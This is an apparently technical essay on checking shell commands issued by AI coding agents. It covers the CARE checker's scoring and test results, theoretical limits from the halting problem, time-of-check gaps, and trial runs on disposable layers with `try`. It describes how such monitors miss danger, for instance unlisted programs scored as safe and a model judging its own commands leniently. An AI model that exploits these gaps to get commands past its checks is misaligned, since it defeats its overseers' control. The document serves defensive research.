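Two other tools often come up in this context, although neither decides whether a command should run. Bashlex is a Python library that only turns bash text into a syntax tree, so it would parse `ls src` and `rm -r src` equally well. ShellCheck goes further, but it checks only how well a script is written. It would warn about the missing quotation marks in a harmless `ls $dir` but not about `rm -r src`, which is correctly written and deletes a directory of source code.

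Liu and colleagues argue that turning either tool into a checker would require adding a policy, a record of where each rule comes from, and a way to withhold judgement on commands with both good and bad uses. CARE is their attempt to add all three.

### How CARE scores a command

CARE, published in July 2026, first normalises the command. It applies a fixed series of rewriting rules that remove outer wrappers, simplify quotation marks and decode some disguised text, without running anything. It keeps the original words alongside the result so that later stages can examine both.

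Bashlex then parses the normalised command. When parsing fails, CARE denies the command if it contains a high-risk word and otherwise passes it to the next stage. In one of the tests, bashlex could not parse 11% of the 65 dangerous bash commands.

Four analyses each give the command a score between 0 and 1.

The structure score comes from the syntax tree. An ordinary pipe scores 0.05, a command substitution scores 0.30, and a pipe that sends text to a program such as bash or Python for execution scores 1.00. If a command contains several of these, the highest score counts.

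The class score depends mainly on which program the command names. CARE has a list of about 250 programs, which it divides into classes.

| Class | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Local writing | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Not on the list | 0.35 | any other program |
| Network transfer | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync`, `scp` |
| Running other commands | 0.60 | `bash`, `source` |
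| Privileges and permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Destruction | 1.00 | `mkfs`, which erases a disk |

Three further classes cover writing to system folders, making changes that survive a restart, and exhausting the machine's resources. Certain options and targets raise the score, up to a maximum of 1.

The path score reflects where the command acts and whether it reads or writes there. CARE follows links to find the real location. Reading a file in the system folder `/etc` scores 0.10, while writing there scores 0.70. Reading or writing a file of passwords or keys scores at least 0.85, because reading a secret may be enough to steal it. Paths inside the project score 0, so this part of CARE cannot distinguish deleting `build` from deleting `src`.

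The pattern score comes from 139 rules about known dangerous combinations. Of these, 92 refer to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 to GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse. The researchers wrote the other 16 themselves. Each rule's score is its author's confidence in it, multiplied by a weight for the source: 1.00 for MITRE, 0.85 for GTFOBins and 0.60 for the researchers' own. The pattern score is again the highest of these scores.

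CARE then adds the four scores with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

It allows the command if the sum is below 0.15 and denies it if the sum is 0.35 or more. Anything between is undecided.

| Command | Class | Path | Pattern | Structure | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cat /etc/os-release` (shows the system's version) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | allow |
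| A dangerous command from the test set | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | undecided |
| A harmless `rsync` upload to another machine | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.345 | undecided |

Liu and colleagues trace the dangerous command in detail. Only its class adds to the sum, which is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. For the upload, the sum is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for automatic denial.

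CARE denies many undecided commands outright. It does so if a catalogue rule matched with high confidence, if the class is both high-risk and high-scoring, or if the command writes to a protected path or touches a secret. The rest go to a model judge, here Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. The judge receives the command, the score and the rules that matched, and is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. It correctly denied the dangerous command in the table and allowed the upload.

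The score itself had given the harmless upload almost twice the total of the dangerous command. Liu and colleagues describe the sum as a risk heuristic that people can audit, not a probability. A score of 0.18 doesn't mean that the command has an 18% chance of causing harm, and a score of 0.03 doesn't prove that `cat` will change nothing. A proof would need a specification for each program, like the one for `mv`. CARE has no specifications, only someone's estimate of how suspicious each feature looks and a threshold that worked well on examples. The same command in the same surroundings always gets the same score, which helps with auditing, but the verdict can still be wrong every time.

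Like Cedar, CARE keeps no history, so it can't enforce the rule about secret files either.

### The test on 549 commands

The 220 dangerous commands in the main test came mostly from two public collections. Atomic Red Team, a library that imitates known attackers' techniques, supplied 137, and RedCode-Exec, also used to test AgentSpec, supplied 71. Nearly all the harmless commands came from NL2Bash, a collection of bash commands with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues used another 1,313 commands to choose CARE's settings, and they never split commands from the same template between that set and the test set.

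| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 string patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a four-layer set of rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B with a general safety instruction | 63.18% | 17.02% | 47.97 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B with a list of threats | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
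| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The researchers counted undecided commands as blocked when they tested CARE without its judge. The comparison may be unfair to OpenClaw4Layer, which they rebuilt from a published description, and to Granite Guardian, which IBM did not design for shell commands.

The model judges did worse than CARE in most respects. Even with a list of threats, Qwen3-Coder-30B missed a third of the dangerous commands and blocked one harmless command in nine. Granite Guardian caught the most, but it blocked almost half of the harmless commands.

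CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 3 of the 329 harmless ones. With only three false positives, the 0.91% rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 2.6%). The judge made little difference. Of 117 undecided commands, CARE denied 94 by its own rules and sent 23 to the judge, which confirmed 20 denials and allowed 3 commands, all harmless `rsync` transfers. That cut false positives from six to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

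The average time is low partly because CARE rarely calls the judge. Half of all commands took at most 0.24 ms, but the slowest 1% took more than 50 ms.

CARE barely interfered with ordinary work because it blocked so few harmless commands. On 300 tasks that each required one shell command, an agent completed 57.00% with CARE and 57.33% with no checker. When the agent had up to five turns per task, it completed 65.33% with or without CARE. Granite Guardian reduced that to 49.33% and issued 529 denials, compared with CARE's four, because a wrongly blocked agent tries again and is often blocked again.

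The dangerous test commands imitate attackers, whereas most harmful commands from agents are honest mistakes, so the detection rate is limited evidence of how many of those mistakes would be caught. A clean-up line with an empty variable, like the one in the Steam script, looks much more like ordinary work than the test commands do. The test is also somewhat circular, because most of CARE's pattern rules refer to the same catalogue that Atomic Red Team uses to label its tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may overlap, and they added tests from elsewhere partly for this reason.

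CARE did worse on two of those collections. On 69 misuses of ordinary programs from GTFOBins, the published scores imply that it caught about 59%, although none of the programs appeared in the part of the catalogue used to write its rules. On 123 snippets from Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks, it caught about 54%. The 22 string patterns caught about 70% of the same snippets, because published attacks tend to reuse the same few phrases. In a third collection, of commands that the researchers had disguised with known techniques, CARE caught about 90%.

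Its false-positive rate in these tests was between 8% and 13%, around ten times as high as in the main test. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous, such as one that deletes temporary files. An agent that often cleans up after itself might produce many such commands.

### What drives the score

Liu and colleagues removed one analysis at a time to see how much each contributed. They did this without the judge and again counted undecided commands as blocked.

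| Version of CARE | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four analyses | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Without the command's class | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| Without the path | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Without the pattern rules | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Without the syntax tree and structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |

Knowing which program will run and where it will act helps more than the catalogue of attack patterns. The syntax tree has a small effect partly because the structure score can add at most 0.10 to the sum, so it cannot move a command past the 0.15 threshold by itself. The tree also helps CARE find the words that the other analyses need, which is important for pipelines.

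The lower threshold has an even larger effect than most of the analyses.

| Lower threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would catch 46 more dangerous commands and block 70 more harmless ones. The change is this large because CARE gives every unrecognized program a class score of 0.35, which adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the sum. This is just over 0.10 but well under the default of 0.15, so at the default setting CARE allows an unrecognized program unless other factors raise the sum enough to block it.

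Another experiment supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the class score from 0.3 to 0.4, network programs scored 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, above the default threshold, while unknown programs scored 0.14, below it. CARE then caught only one more dangerous command. With a weight of 0.6, and less weight on the other analyses, unknown programs reached 0.21, and the detection and false-positive rates were identical to those with the threshold at 0.10.

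Most of CARE's misses in the main test therefore probably involve programs that are not on its list. CARE treats these programs as safe by default, which a sound checker could not do. This is much of the reason it blocks so few harmless commands.

### When the same model writes and judges

The main test used commands that people had collected. To test behaviour closer to an agent's, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B harmful tasks from RedCode-Exec and recorded 600 commands it generated. They ran these in isolated Docker containers and measured realised harm, the share of commands that a checker allowed and that then ran successfully.

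| Checker | Commands denied | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.83% |
| 22 string patterns | 8.17% | 72.67% |
| CARE without its judge | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| CARE | 38.67% | 52.50% |
| Granite Guardian | 71.83% | 26.33% |

Even without a checker, a quarter of the commands failed to run. CARE's static part halved the harm, but adding the judge reversed much of that reduction. The figures imply that the judge allowed 92 commands that the static part would have blocked, and that 91 more commands ran successfully as a result. In the main test, the judge had allowed no dangerous commands.

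Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because Qwen3-Coder-30B had both written the commands and judged them. A model may be less likely to flag a harmful command phrased in its own style. The explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not repeat the experiment with a judge from another family of models. If correct, it would be a practical concern for any company that uses the same model as agent and judge.

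Another result suggests that the judge has weaknesses of its own. In one variant of the main test, the researchers switched off the rule that automatically denies undecided commands that touch secrets or write to protected paths. The judge then had to decide 88 commands instead of 23, and the detection rate fell from 75.91% to 70.00%. Most of those dangerous commands came from public collections, not from Qwen3-Coder-30B.

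Liu and colleagues consider the static version the more conservative choice for agents that might receive malicious instructions. They also caution that a command's success in a container is only a rough indicator of damage to a real machine, so the figures are better for comparing checkers than for estimating risk.

### When harmful commands are rare

In the main test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. An agent doing ordinary work would produce far fewer, so a larger share of CARE's blocks would be false alarms.

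Suppose that 1% of 10,000 commands are harmful. CARE would block 75.91% of the 100 harmful commands, or about 76, and miss about 24. It would also block 0.91% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 90. More than half of the roughly 166 blocked commands would therefore be harmless.

In general, if p is the share of commands that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

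| Harmful commands in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless commands blocked | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 759 | 241 | 82 | 10% |
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 92% |

The number of harmless commands blocked hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the commands in every row are harmless. The number of harmful commands blocked falls as the total number of harmful commands falls.

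These results use the false-positive rate from the main test. At the 8% to 13% that CARE reached in the harder tests, it would block about 800 to 1,300 harmless commands in 10,000.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the agent tries another command, it loses a few seconds. If the harness asks a person, the alarm adds to the prompt fatigue seen among Anthropic's paid testers. Course slides from UT Austin identify the rules about when an agent must ask as both the source of this fatigue and the place to fix it. A reviewer who finds that most alarms are false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

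A stricter CARE would miss fewer harmful commands but block many more harmless ones. With the lower threshold at 0.10 and no judge, it would catch about 97 of the 100 harmful commands and block about 2,290 harmless ones, roughly 24 for every harmful command stopped.

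## What cannot be known from the command text

CARE misses about a quarter of the dangerous commands in its main test. A longer list of programs would catch some of them, but no list would catch them all. One reason is that it is mathematically impossible for a program to decide exactly what every other program will do. A more common reason is that the text of a command leaves out many of the facts that determine its effects.

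### The halting problem

Suppose someone claims to have an exact checker for the policy "never delete the folder `build`". The checker reads any command, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the command would ever delete the folder. Now take any program `p` that only computes in memory, and so deletes nothing itself, and give the checker this line:

```
p; rm -r build
```

The shell starts `rm` only after `p` has finished, so the line deletes the `build` folder exactly when `p` eventually stops. A checker that decides whether the line deletes the folder therefore also decides whether `p` stops.

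Deciding this for every program is called the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it, even for programs like `p` that only compute. The idea of the proof fits in one line of shell. Suppose a command `halts` succeeds if a given script eventually stops, and fails if the script runs forever. Someone could then save this line as a script:

```
while halts "$0"; do :; done
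```

Here `$0` is the script's own path, and `:` does nothing. If `halts` succeeds, meaning the script will stop, the loop repeats forever. If `halts` fails, meaning the script will run forever, the loop ends and the script stops. Either way `halts` is wrong, so no such command can exist. The exact checker cannot exist either, because it could be used to build `halts`.

An exact checker may have to solve an open problem in mathematics to determine whether a command will delete a directory. The Goldbach conjecture, unresolved since 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program `p` could test the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. A command that runs `p` and deletes `build` after `p` stops would delete `build` only if the conjecture is false, so correctly determining whether the deletion happens would settle the conjecture.

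Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly decide it in all cases. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever sends a message. Whether the program's text contains the letters `rm` is not a semantic property, and is easy to check. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. If deletions and network traffic count as part of a program's output, almost any useful policy for an agent depends on a non-trivial semantic property.

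Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle detect an endless loop by waiting for the machine to return to an earlier state. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so this is impractical.

### What remains possible

The theorem rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict, never allows a forbidden command and never blocks a harmless one. Any two of these are possible together. Running a program and watching it doesn't always produce a verdict. If the program is going to delete the folder, it will do so after a finite time, but no amount of waiting proves that it never will. A bug finder such as SaSh will miss some errors, while a sound checker will block some harmless commands.

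No sound checker is the best possible. Each one must refuse at least one harmless command, because the theorem rules out an exact checker. Adding that command to the checker's list of permitted commands gives a sound checker that refuses slightly less. A checker's practical value depends on how many harmless commands it refuses in an agent's ordinary work, which the theorem does not determine. A checker that knows the state of the disk can easily decide a command such as `rm build/app.o`.

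A checker can refuse a very large number of commands if it has little information about the machine, just as SaSh would warn about most `rm` commands without its optimistic assumptions. Checking more possibilities also takes longer. When Lazarek and colleagues switched off those assumptions and SaSh's other optimisations, SaSh found 97 of the 116 documented bugs within a minute, compared with 115 for the full system.

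The halting argument applies even when a checker has the complete text of `p`, and in practice a checker often has much less. How far better models can compensate depends on what information is missing, whether those models are formal descriptions of commands and machines or language models that read the commands.

### Unknown state

The text of `python report.py` doesn't specify which `python` program will run. Many machines have several versions, and the order of the folders in `PATH` determines which one starts. Other commands depend on other parts of the machine's state.

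| Command | What the text leaves open | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -r "$OUT"` | which folder it deletes | the shell's variables |
| `python report.py` | which version of Python runs | `PATH` and the folders it lists |
| `git push` | which server receives the work | the project's git settings |
| `cp log.txt latest` | whether `latest` is a file, a folder or a link to another place | the disk |

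The harm a command does can depend on the folder it is run from. Lazarek and colleagues describe a bug in debootstrap, a Debian script that installs a basic system into a folder. If the name of the target folder is empty, the script uses the current folder as its target and later deletes it. For the person who reported the bug, the current folder was their home folder. The same command run in an empty folder would have done almost no harm. Reading only the line that deletes the folder would not have revealed the problem, because the script chooses its target 276 lines earlier.

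Better models help most when the missing facts are on the machine, because a checker can look them up just before the command runs. It has to look in the right place, such as the variables in the agent's shell session rather than those in the checker's own process. It also needs a description of each program that identifies which settings matter. For a familiar command in an ordinary project, the right lookups and descriptions can remove nearly all the uncertainty.

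### Programs that run other code

Like `make clean`, `make test` takes its instructions from a file in the project. Those instructions usually start a test program, which runs the project's own code and its libraries. Tests for a clean-up function may well create and delete folders. To find out which ones, a checker would have to follow the instructions through the test program, the project's code and the libraries.

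Sometimes the code is available to the checker. If the agent wrote `tidy.py` a minute ago, the script is on the disk and the checker can read it. A package installer is harder to check because it fetches code from a server, often including scripts that run during installation. Lazarek and colleagues discuss a fairly common way of installing software in their 2025 paper:

```
curl sw.com/up.sh | sh
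```

`curl` downloads a script, and the pipe passes it to a shell. When a checker examines this command, the script is still on another machine. The researchers propose putting a verifier in the pipe to receive the script before the shell does. The user could name a folder that the script must not read or change. The verifier would prove as much as it could in advance, and a monitor would cover the rest. This is a proposal for a future tool, but it shows the benefit of checking the code after it arrives.

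Even with a script's code, a checker cannot always determine what the script will do. `tidy.py` is written in a general-purpose language, so the halting argument applies to it directly. A sound checker can allow the scripts it manages to analyse but must refuse the others. It also needs specifications for the libraries the scripts use.

A more capable language model may understand unfamiliar code better, but only if it receives that code. Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy written out for it. It did not detect attacks inside scripts in either setup, because a script's behaviour cannot be determined from the command line. The researchers were comparing auto mode with their own system. A judge that also received the scripts might do better.

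### Changes between the check and the execution

A checker's description of the machine can be accurate when it checks a command but out of date by the time the command runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose a project stores each night's test results in a dated folder, and a link called `latest` points to the newest folder. The user asks the agent to delete Monday's results, and the agent proposes `rm latest/*`.

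| Time | Event | `latest` points to |
|---|---|---|
| 23:58 | The checker follows the link, finds Monday's results and asks the user | Monday |
| 00:00 | The nightly tests finish and move the link | Tuesday |
| 00:03 | The user approves, and the shell runs the command | Tuesday |

The command deletes results that nobody has read, although the checker was right about `rm` and about where the link pointed when it looked.

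The risk grows with the gap between the check and the command's execution. If the link moves once a day at a random moment, the chance that it moves during CARE's average checking time of 2.32 ms is about one in 37 million. If a person takes ten minutes to approve the command, the chance is about 0.7%. These estimates apply only to accidents, because an attacker could choose when to make the change. A compound line can also create a gap. In `make test && rm latest/*`, the shell runs `rm` only after the tests pass, which may be an hour after the check.

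Liu and colleagues leave this problem outside CARE's scope and rely on other defences. A better description of `rm` would not help, because the relevant fact does not yet exist when the checker runs. The checker must therefore either make optimistic assumptions, which is unsound, or block too much, which is the dilemma Greenberg and colleagues described.

The system can close the gap between checking a command and running it by preventing other programs from changing the relevant files until the command has finished, or by deciding whether to allow each action at the moment it happens. For example, the kernel checks permission to delete a file within the same system call that deletes it.

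### Effects that build up over a sequence

If `cd build` fails, a following `rm -r ./*` deletes the project's files, even if an agent with a persistent shell session sends the two commands in separate tool calls. The `./` refers to the session's current folder, which the command text does not show.

One of SaSh's test scripts, a backup script for the database MongoDB, contains a less obvious example. Lazarek and colleagues explain that its developers had written comments with `//`, as in the language C, when the shell expects `#`. A made-up line with the same mistake would be:

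```
DIR=/backup // where the copies go
```

The shell treats `//` as a program name, tries to run it and fails. An assignment before a program's name applies only to that program, so `DIR` has no value when later lines use it. In the real script, this kind of typo could cause the loss of a database, even though the later lines looked reasonable by themselves.

Sistla and colleagues give an example that involves no typing mistake. A company lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site, but not the company's server inventory.

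| Step | Action | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | allow |
| 2 | copy the inventory over `report.txt` | allow |
| 3 | upload `report.txt` | deny |

The commands for steps 1 and 3 are identical. A checker that considers only the text must give them the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them, even with a perfect description of the upload program.

The checker must track the effects of earlier commands. For the upload, it must record that `report.txt` now contains the inventory. For the deletion, it must use the session's current folder, which it can look up if the agent waits for `cd` to finish before sending `rm`.

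Better models can close much of this gap if they cover the whole session, as SaSh already covers a whole script. However, uncertainty accumulates over the session. If a checker cannot tell whether an earlier script copied the inventory, it has to treat every file the script wrote as a possible copy, and may block several harmless uploads.

### Many commands with the same effect

`ls`, `find .`, `tree` and `echo *` all list files. If a user forbids `ls` to keep long listings out of the conversation, the agent may innocently use one of the others. Likewise, a list of deletion programs does not cover every way to lose data, because `mv` can destroy a file by overwriting it and a misplaced `>` can empty a file before any program starts.

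A policy can describe an effect in a few words, but a list of forbidden commands has to name every program and option that can produce it. The number of such programs grows whenever someone installs new software, and it has no upper limit because the agent can write its own programs. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined over 1,700 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them failed to block operations their users would expect them to block.

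With command specifications, a policy can refer directly to what a command does. For example, it can forbid any command whose specification includes deleting a file outside `build`. A sound checker still has to refuse programs that have no specification.

Whatever its name, a program normally has to go through the kernel to delete a file, and Linux has only a small number of system calls for this. A rule on those calls can apply regardless of which program makes them.

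### Effects on other machines

Fetching a web page usually changes nothing, but fetching the "unsubscribe" link in a newsletter may remove someone from a mailing list. The two actions can look the same from the local machine, where a program sends a request and receives some text. They differ in what the server does with the request.

The text of `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020` doesn't show whether the database will delete ten rows or ten million, whether the connection leads to a test database or the real one, or whether the database has a rule that also deletes the matching invoices. A deletion from cloud storage may be reversible or permanent, depending on whether the owner has switched on version history.

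Watching system calls on the local machine does not solve this problem. Tether can detect a program's connection to a database, but it does not model what a query does there. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested a stricter policy that blocks connections to database services and access to the files where databases store their data. This policy prevents unknown effects, but it also blocks harmless queries. The researchers suggest that a future version could translate each query into database-specific actions and track how data moves between tables.

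A model of a remote database would help if the checker knew the database's structure and rules, but other people control the database and can change it without notice. The database itself is a more reliable source. If the agent's account is read-only, the database will reject any query that tries to delete rows. Many databases can also make a change provisionally, report how many rows it affected, and then undo it.

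### Purpose

Suppose a sign-up form checks the user's age, and an agent changes the minimum with `sed`, a program that edits text. In one project it runs the first of these commands, and in another it runs the second:

```
sed -i 's/18/21/' signup.py
sed -i 's/21/18/' signup.py
```

Either edit could be a correct repair or a serious mistake, depending on what the user asked for and perhaps on the law in a particular country. With either edit, `sed` reads `signup.py`, writes a new version of the same length and replaces the old one with it.

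A rule about files and networks depends on facts such as which program changed which file and where data went. These facts are the same for both edits, so the rule must allow both or block both. Memory of the agent's earlier actions helped with the two uploads, but it doesn't help here because those actions could also be the same. Blocking both edits would protect the form, but it would also stop the agent from working on the code.

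Sistla and colleagues reach the same conclusion about harmful changes to code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. They argue that no formal monitor can prevent such changes without making the agent less useful. They found that 22% and 28% of runs in their two collections required someone or something to interpret the content.

A monitor could distinguish the two edits by recording the characters that `sed` writes. The policy would then have to state which characters are correct, which requires specifying how the form should behave. Programmers often do this with tests. For example, a test that checks whether an 18-year-old can register would pass after one edit and fail after the other. But tests cover only the requirements that somebody has written down.

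The one documented bug that SaSh missed also depended on intent. Lazarek and colleagues say SaSh could catch it by treating every folder a user names as critical, but that this would produce many false warnings.

The missing information is in the user's request and the conversation around it. A model judge can receive both along with the edit, so it can at least assess whether the edit matches them. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a trusted classifier of this kind could supply Tether with descriptions of what the agent is doing. Tether's guarantees would then depend on the classifier being right.

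### Which methods can help

In the table below, "yes" means a method has access to the information needed to answer the question, though a particular product may still get the answer wrong. The static check can look up the machine's state and keep a record of earlier commands. The monitor also has a memory, while confinement consists of fixed kernel limits on files and network connections.

"Partly" covers several kinds of limitation. A static check can analyse some scripts but not all. A trial run shows the actual effects of a command, but the real files may change before the system applies the results. Confinement can block a connection to a database, but it cannot distinguish a harmless query from a harmful one. A model judge's verdict depends on the information the harness gives it.

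| Cause | Text alone | Static check with state and memory | Trial run | Monitor | Confinement | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown state | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Programs that run other code | no | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Changes between check and execution | no | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Sequences | no | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
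| Many commands with the same effect | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Effects on other machines | no | partly | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Purpose | no | no | no | no | no | partly |

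## Running a command on a disposable copy first

A trial run on a disposable layer needs no command specifications, because a person or a program inspects the changes a command has made instead of predicting them. It therefore works for programs that have no specification, such as a script the agent just wrote.

A copy-on-write layer copies a file only when the command is about to change it, because copying the whole disk before every command would take far too long.

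### A small folder in two layers

On Linux, the usual way to build such a layer is with OverlayFS, a part of the kernel that presents several folders as one. The lower layer holds the real files, and the upper layer starts empty. When a program opens a file, OverlayFS looks in the upper layer first and then in the lower one. All changes go into the upper layer.

Suppose a folder holds three website files, and an agent proposes a script that reads `style.css`, edits `index.html`, creates `about.html` and deletes `old.html`.

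| Step | Real folder | Upper layer | What the script finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `index.html`, `style.css`, `old.html` | empty | the three real files |
| Read `style.css` | unchanged | empty | the three real files |
| Edit `index.html` | unchanged | edited copy of `index.html` | the edited `index.html`, `style.css`, `old.html` |
| Create `about.html` | unchanged | the same, plus `about.html` | the same, plus `about.html` |
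| Delete `old.html` | unchanged | the same, plus a marker for `old.html` | the edited `index.html`, `style.css`, `about.html` |

The marker is called a whiteout, and it hides the real file of the same name. At the end, the upper layer contains all the changes: one modified file, one new file and one deletion. To merge them, the system replaces `index.html`, moves `about.html` into the real folder and deletes `old.html`. To discard them, the system deletes the upper layer.

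According to the kernel's documentation, *Overlay Filesystem* by Brown, OverlayFS normally copies a whole file as soon as a program opens it for writing, even if the program then changes nothing. Correcting one character in a 20-gigabyte file therefore means copying all 20 gigabytes.

With an upper layer, a script that writes a file and reads it back finds what it wrote. A simpler design intercepts each change and reports success without making the change, as the Linux tool `maybe` does (Kitt, 2016, *maybe(1)*). Under that design, the script would not find what it wrote and might then behave quite differently from a real run.

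### Isolated program execution

The idea dates back to at least 2003, when *Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar) presented Alcatraz, a Linux prototype for running untrusted programs. Alcatraz intercepted file operations and redirected changes to a "modification cache" that other programs couldn't see. When the untrusted program ended, the user received a summary of the modified files, could open them in ordinary viewers, and then committed or discarded the changes.

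A longer account, *Alcatraz* by Liang, Sun and colleagues, calls the principle one-way isolation. An isolated program can read the real system, but its changes don't reach that system until the user accepts them. In one test, the researchers installed a web browser and chose the system folder `/usr/bin` by mistake. The summary of changes listed many new files there, so they discarded the installation and repeated it with the right folder. In another, they altered a photo-album program to also add a key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's account, and this change was easy to spot in the summary.

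### `try` and semisolates

The main current system is `try`, a command that users put in front of another command. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the environment that `try` creates a semisolate, because the isolation is only partial. A semisolate starts with the user's real files, whereas a container normally starts with its own file system.

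One of their examples is a clean-up script that a language model wrote, which has the same flaw as the Steam script. Under `try`, the script runs to the end. The user then sees a list of changes, starting with the deletion of `/home` and `/etc`, and chooses whether to apply them.

A run has three stages:

1. `try` creates an upper layer for each top-level folder, such as `/home` and `/usr`, and combines these layers into one view of the disk. It can hide chosen files from the command at this point.
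2. It starts the command in separate namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the system. The command can't send signals to processes outside. Namespaces also let `try` set up the layers without administrator rights.
3. When the command ends, `try` lists the changes. The user can apply them all, discard them all, or choose among them by path.

Users can also save the changes under a name and start another run on top of them. An agent's second command can then use the results of its first while the real files remain untouched, and the user can still discard both sets of changes.

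A partial merge can be inconsistent, for example if it includes a new file but not the new folder that contains it. `try` warns about such a choice, and the user can choose again because the layer is saved.

### What the tests showed

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads in five groups. They ran each workload with and without `try` and compared checksums of the entire file tree afterward. The checksums matched once they had applied the changes from the `try` run.

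| Workloads (five in each group) | Running time with `try` |
|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT, such as sorting 10 million lines | 1.1 to 1.9 times an ordinary run |
| Shell programs, with a record of which files each command uses | 1.0 to 1.7 times an ordinary run |
| Software projects with risky scripts that run at each commit | 1.0 to 1.3 times an ordinary run |
| `cp`, `ls`, `rm`, `sed` and `xargs`, with many combinations of options | 1.7 to 8.3 times an ordinary run |
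| Commands with a rehearsal option of their own | 4.9 to 82.6 times the built-in rehearsal |

The high ratios come mostly from very short commands, because setting up a semisolate takes a roughly fixed amount of time. A program that does nothing took 165 milliseconds under `try`. At that rate, an agent that issues 300 short commands would spend about 50 seconds on trial runs. That is tolerable for most tasks, although a static checker such as CARE is far faster.

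`try` was also between 1.1 and 225.7 times as fast as Docker, a widely used container system. The largest gap was for a search through a million files. The researchers had configured Docker for full isolation, which meant copying files in and out, so the comparison is weak evidence about containers that share folders with the host.

These tests show that `try` captures changes and applies them correctly. They don't measure how often a reviewer would recognise a harmful change in the list.

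A semisolate also differs from the real system in ways that can affect the result. Programs inside it appear to run as the administrator, so they can write to files marked read-only, and a trial run may succeed where an ordinary run would stop with an error. Programs that switch to another user's account may fail. According to Brown's documentation, if a file on OverlayFS has two names (hard links), editing it under one name leaves the old contents under the other by default.

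Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against everyday mistakes, and their design doesn't cover malicious programs that know about it. The project's description, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that `try` is not a full sandbox and that people shouldn't use it for commands they don't trust. `try` therefore suits an agent that makes mistakes better than one that follows planted instructions.

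### Built-in rehearsal options

Some programs can preview their changes without making them. `rsync --dry-run` lists the files that `rsync` would copy or delete. Terraform sets up servers and other cloud resources from a written description, and `terraform plan` compares that description with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy.

A built-in rehearsal takes very little time because the program skips the actual work. In tests by Lamprou and colleagues, built-in rehearsals took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 seconds for the same commands under `try`. A built-in rehearsal can also cover things that no local layer can copy. For example, `terraform plan` can list the deletion of a remote database, but only if Terraform manages it.

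A program's built-in rehearsal is accurate only if the developers have kept it consistent with the real operation, because the two often take different code paths. Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the built-in rehearsals of five commands. For `git clean`, `patch` and `stow`, both methods reported the same changes. For `rename`, the reports differed only in form, since `try` lists a renamed file as one deletion and one creation. But when `rsync`'s rehearsal was run with the log-file option, it left out some effects, while `try` reported them all.

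Most commands, including `find`, have no dry-run option. For example, `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` deletes every file with `tmp` in its name, with no option to preview the deletions. `try -n` provides a dry run for any command by executing it, listing the changes and discarding them.

### When the real files change before the merge

A trial run narrows the gap between the check and the execution because the reviewed changes are the ones the system will apply. However, the real files can still change between the run and the merge. If a colleague edits the real `index.html` during that time, replacing it with the copy from the upper layer would erase those edits.

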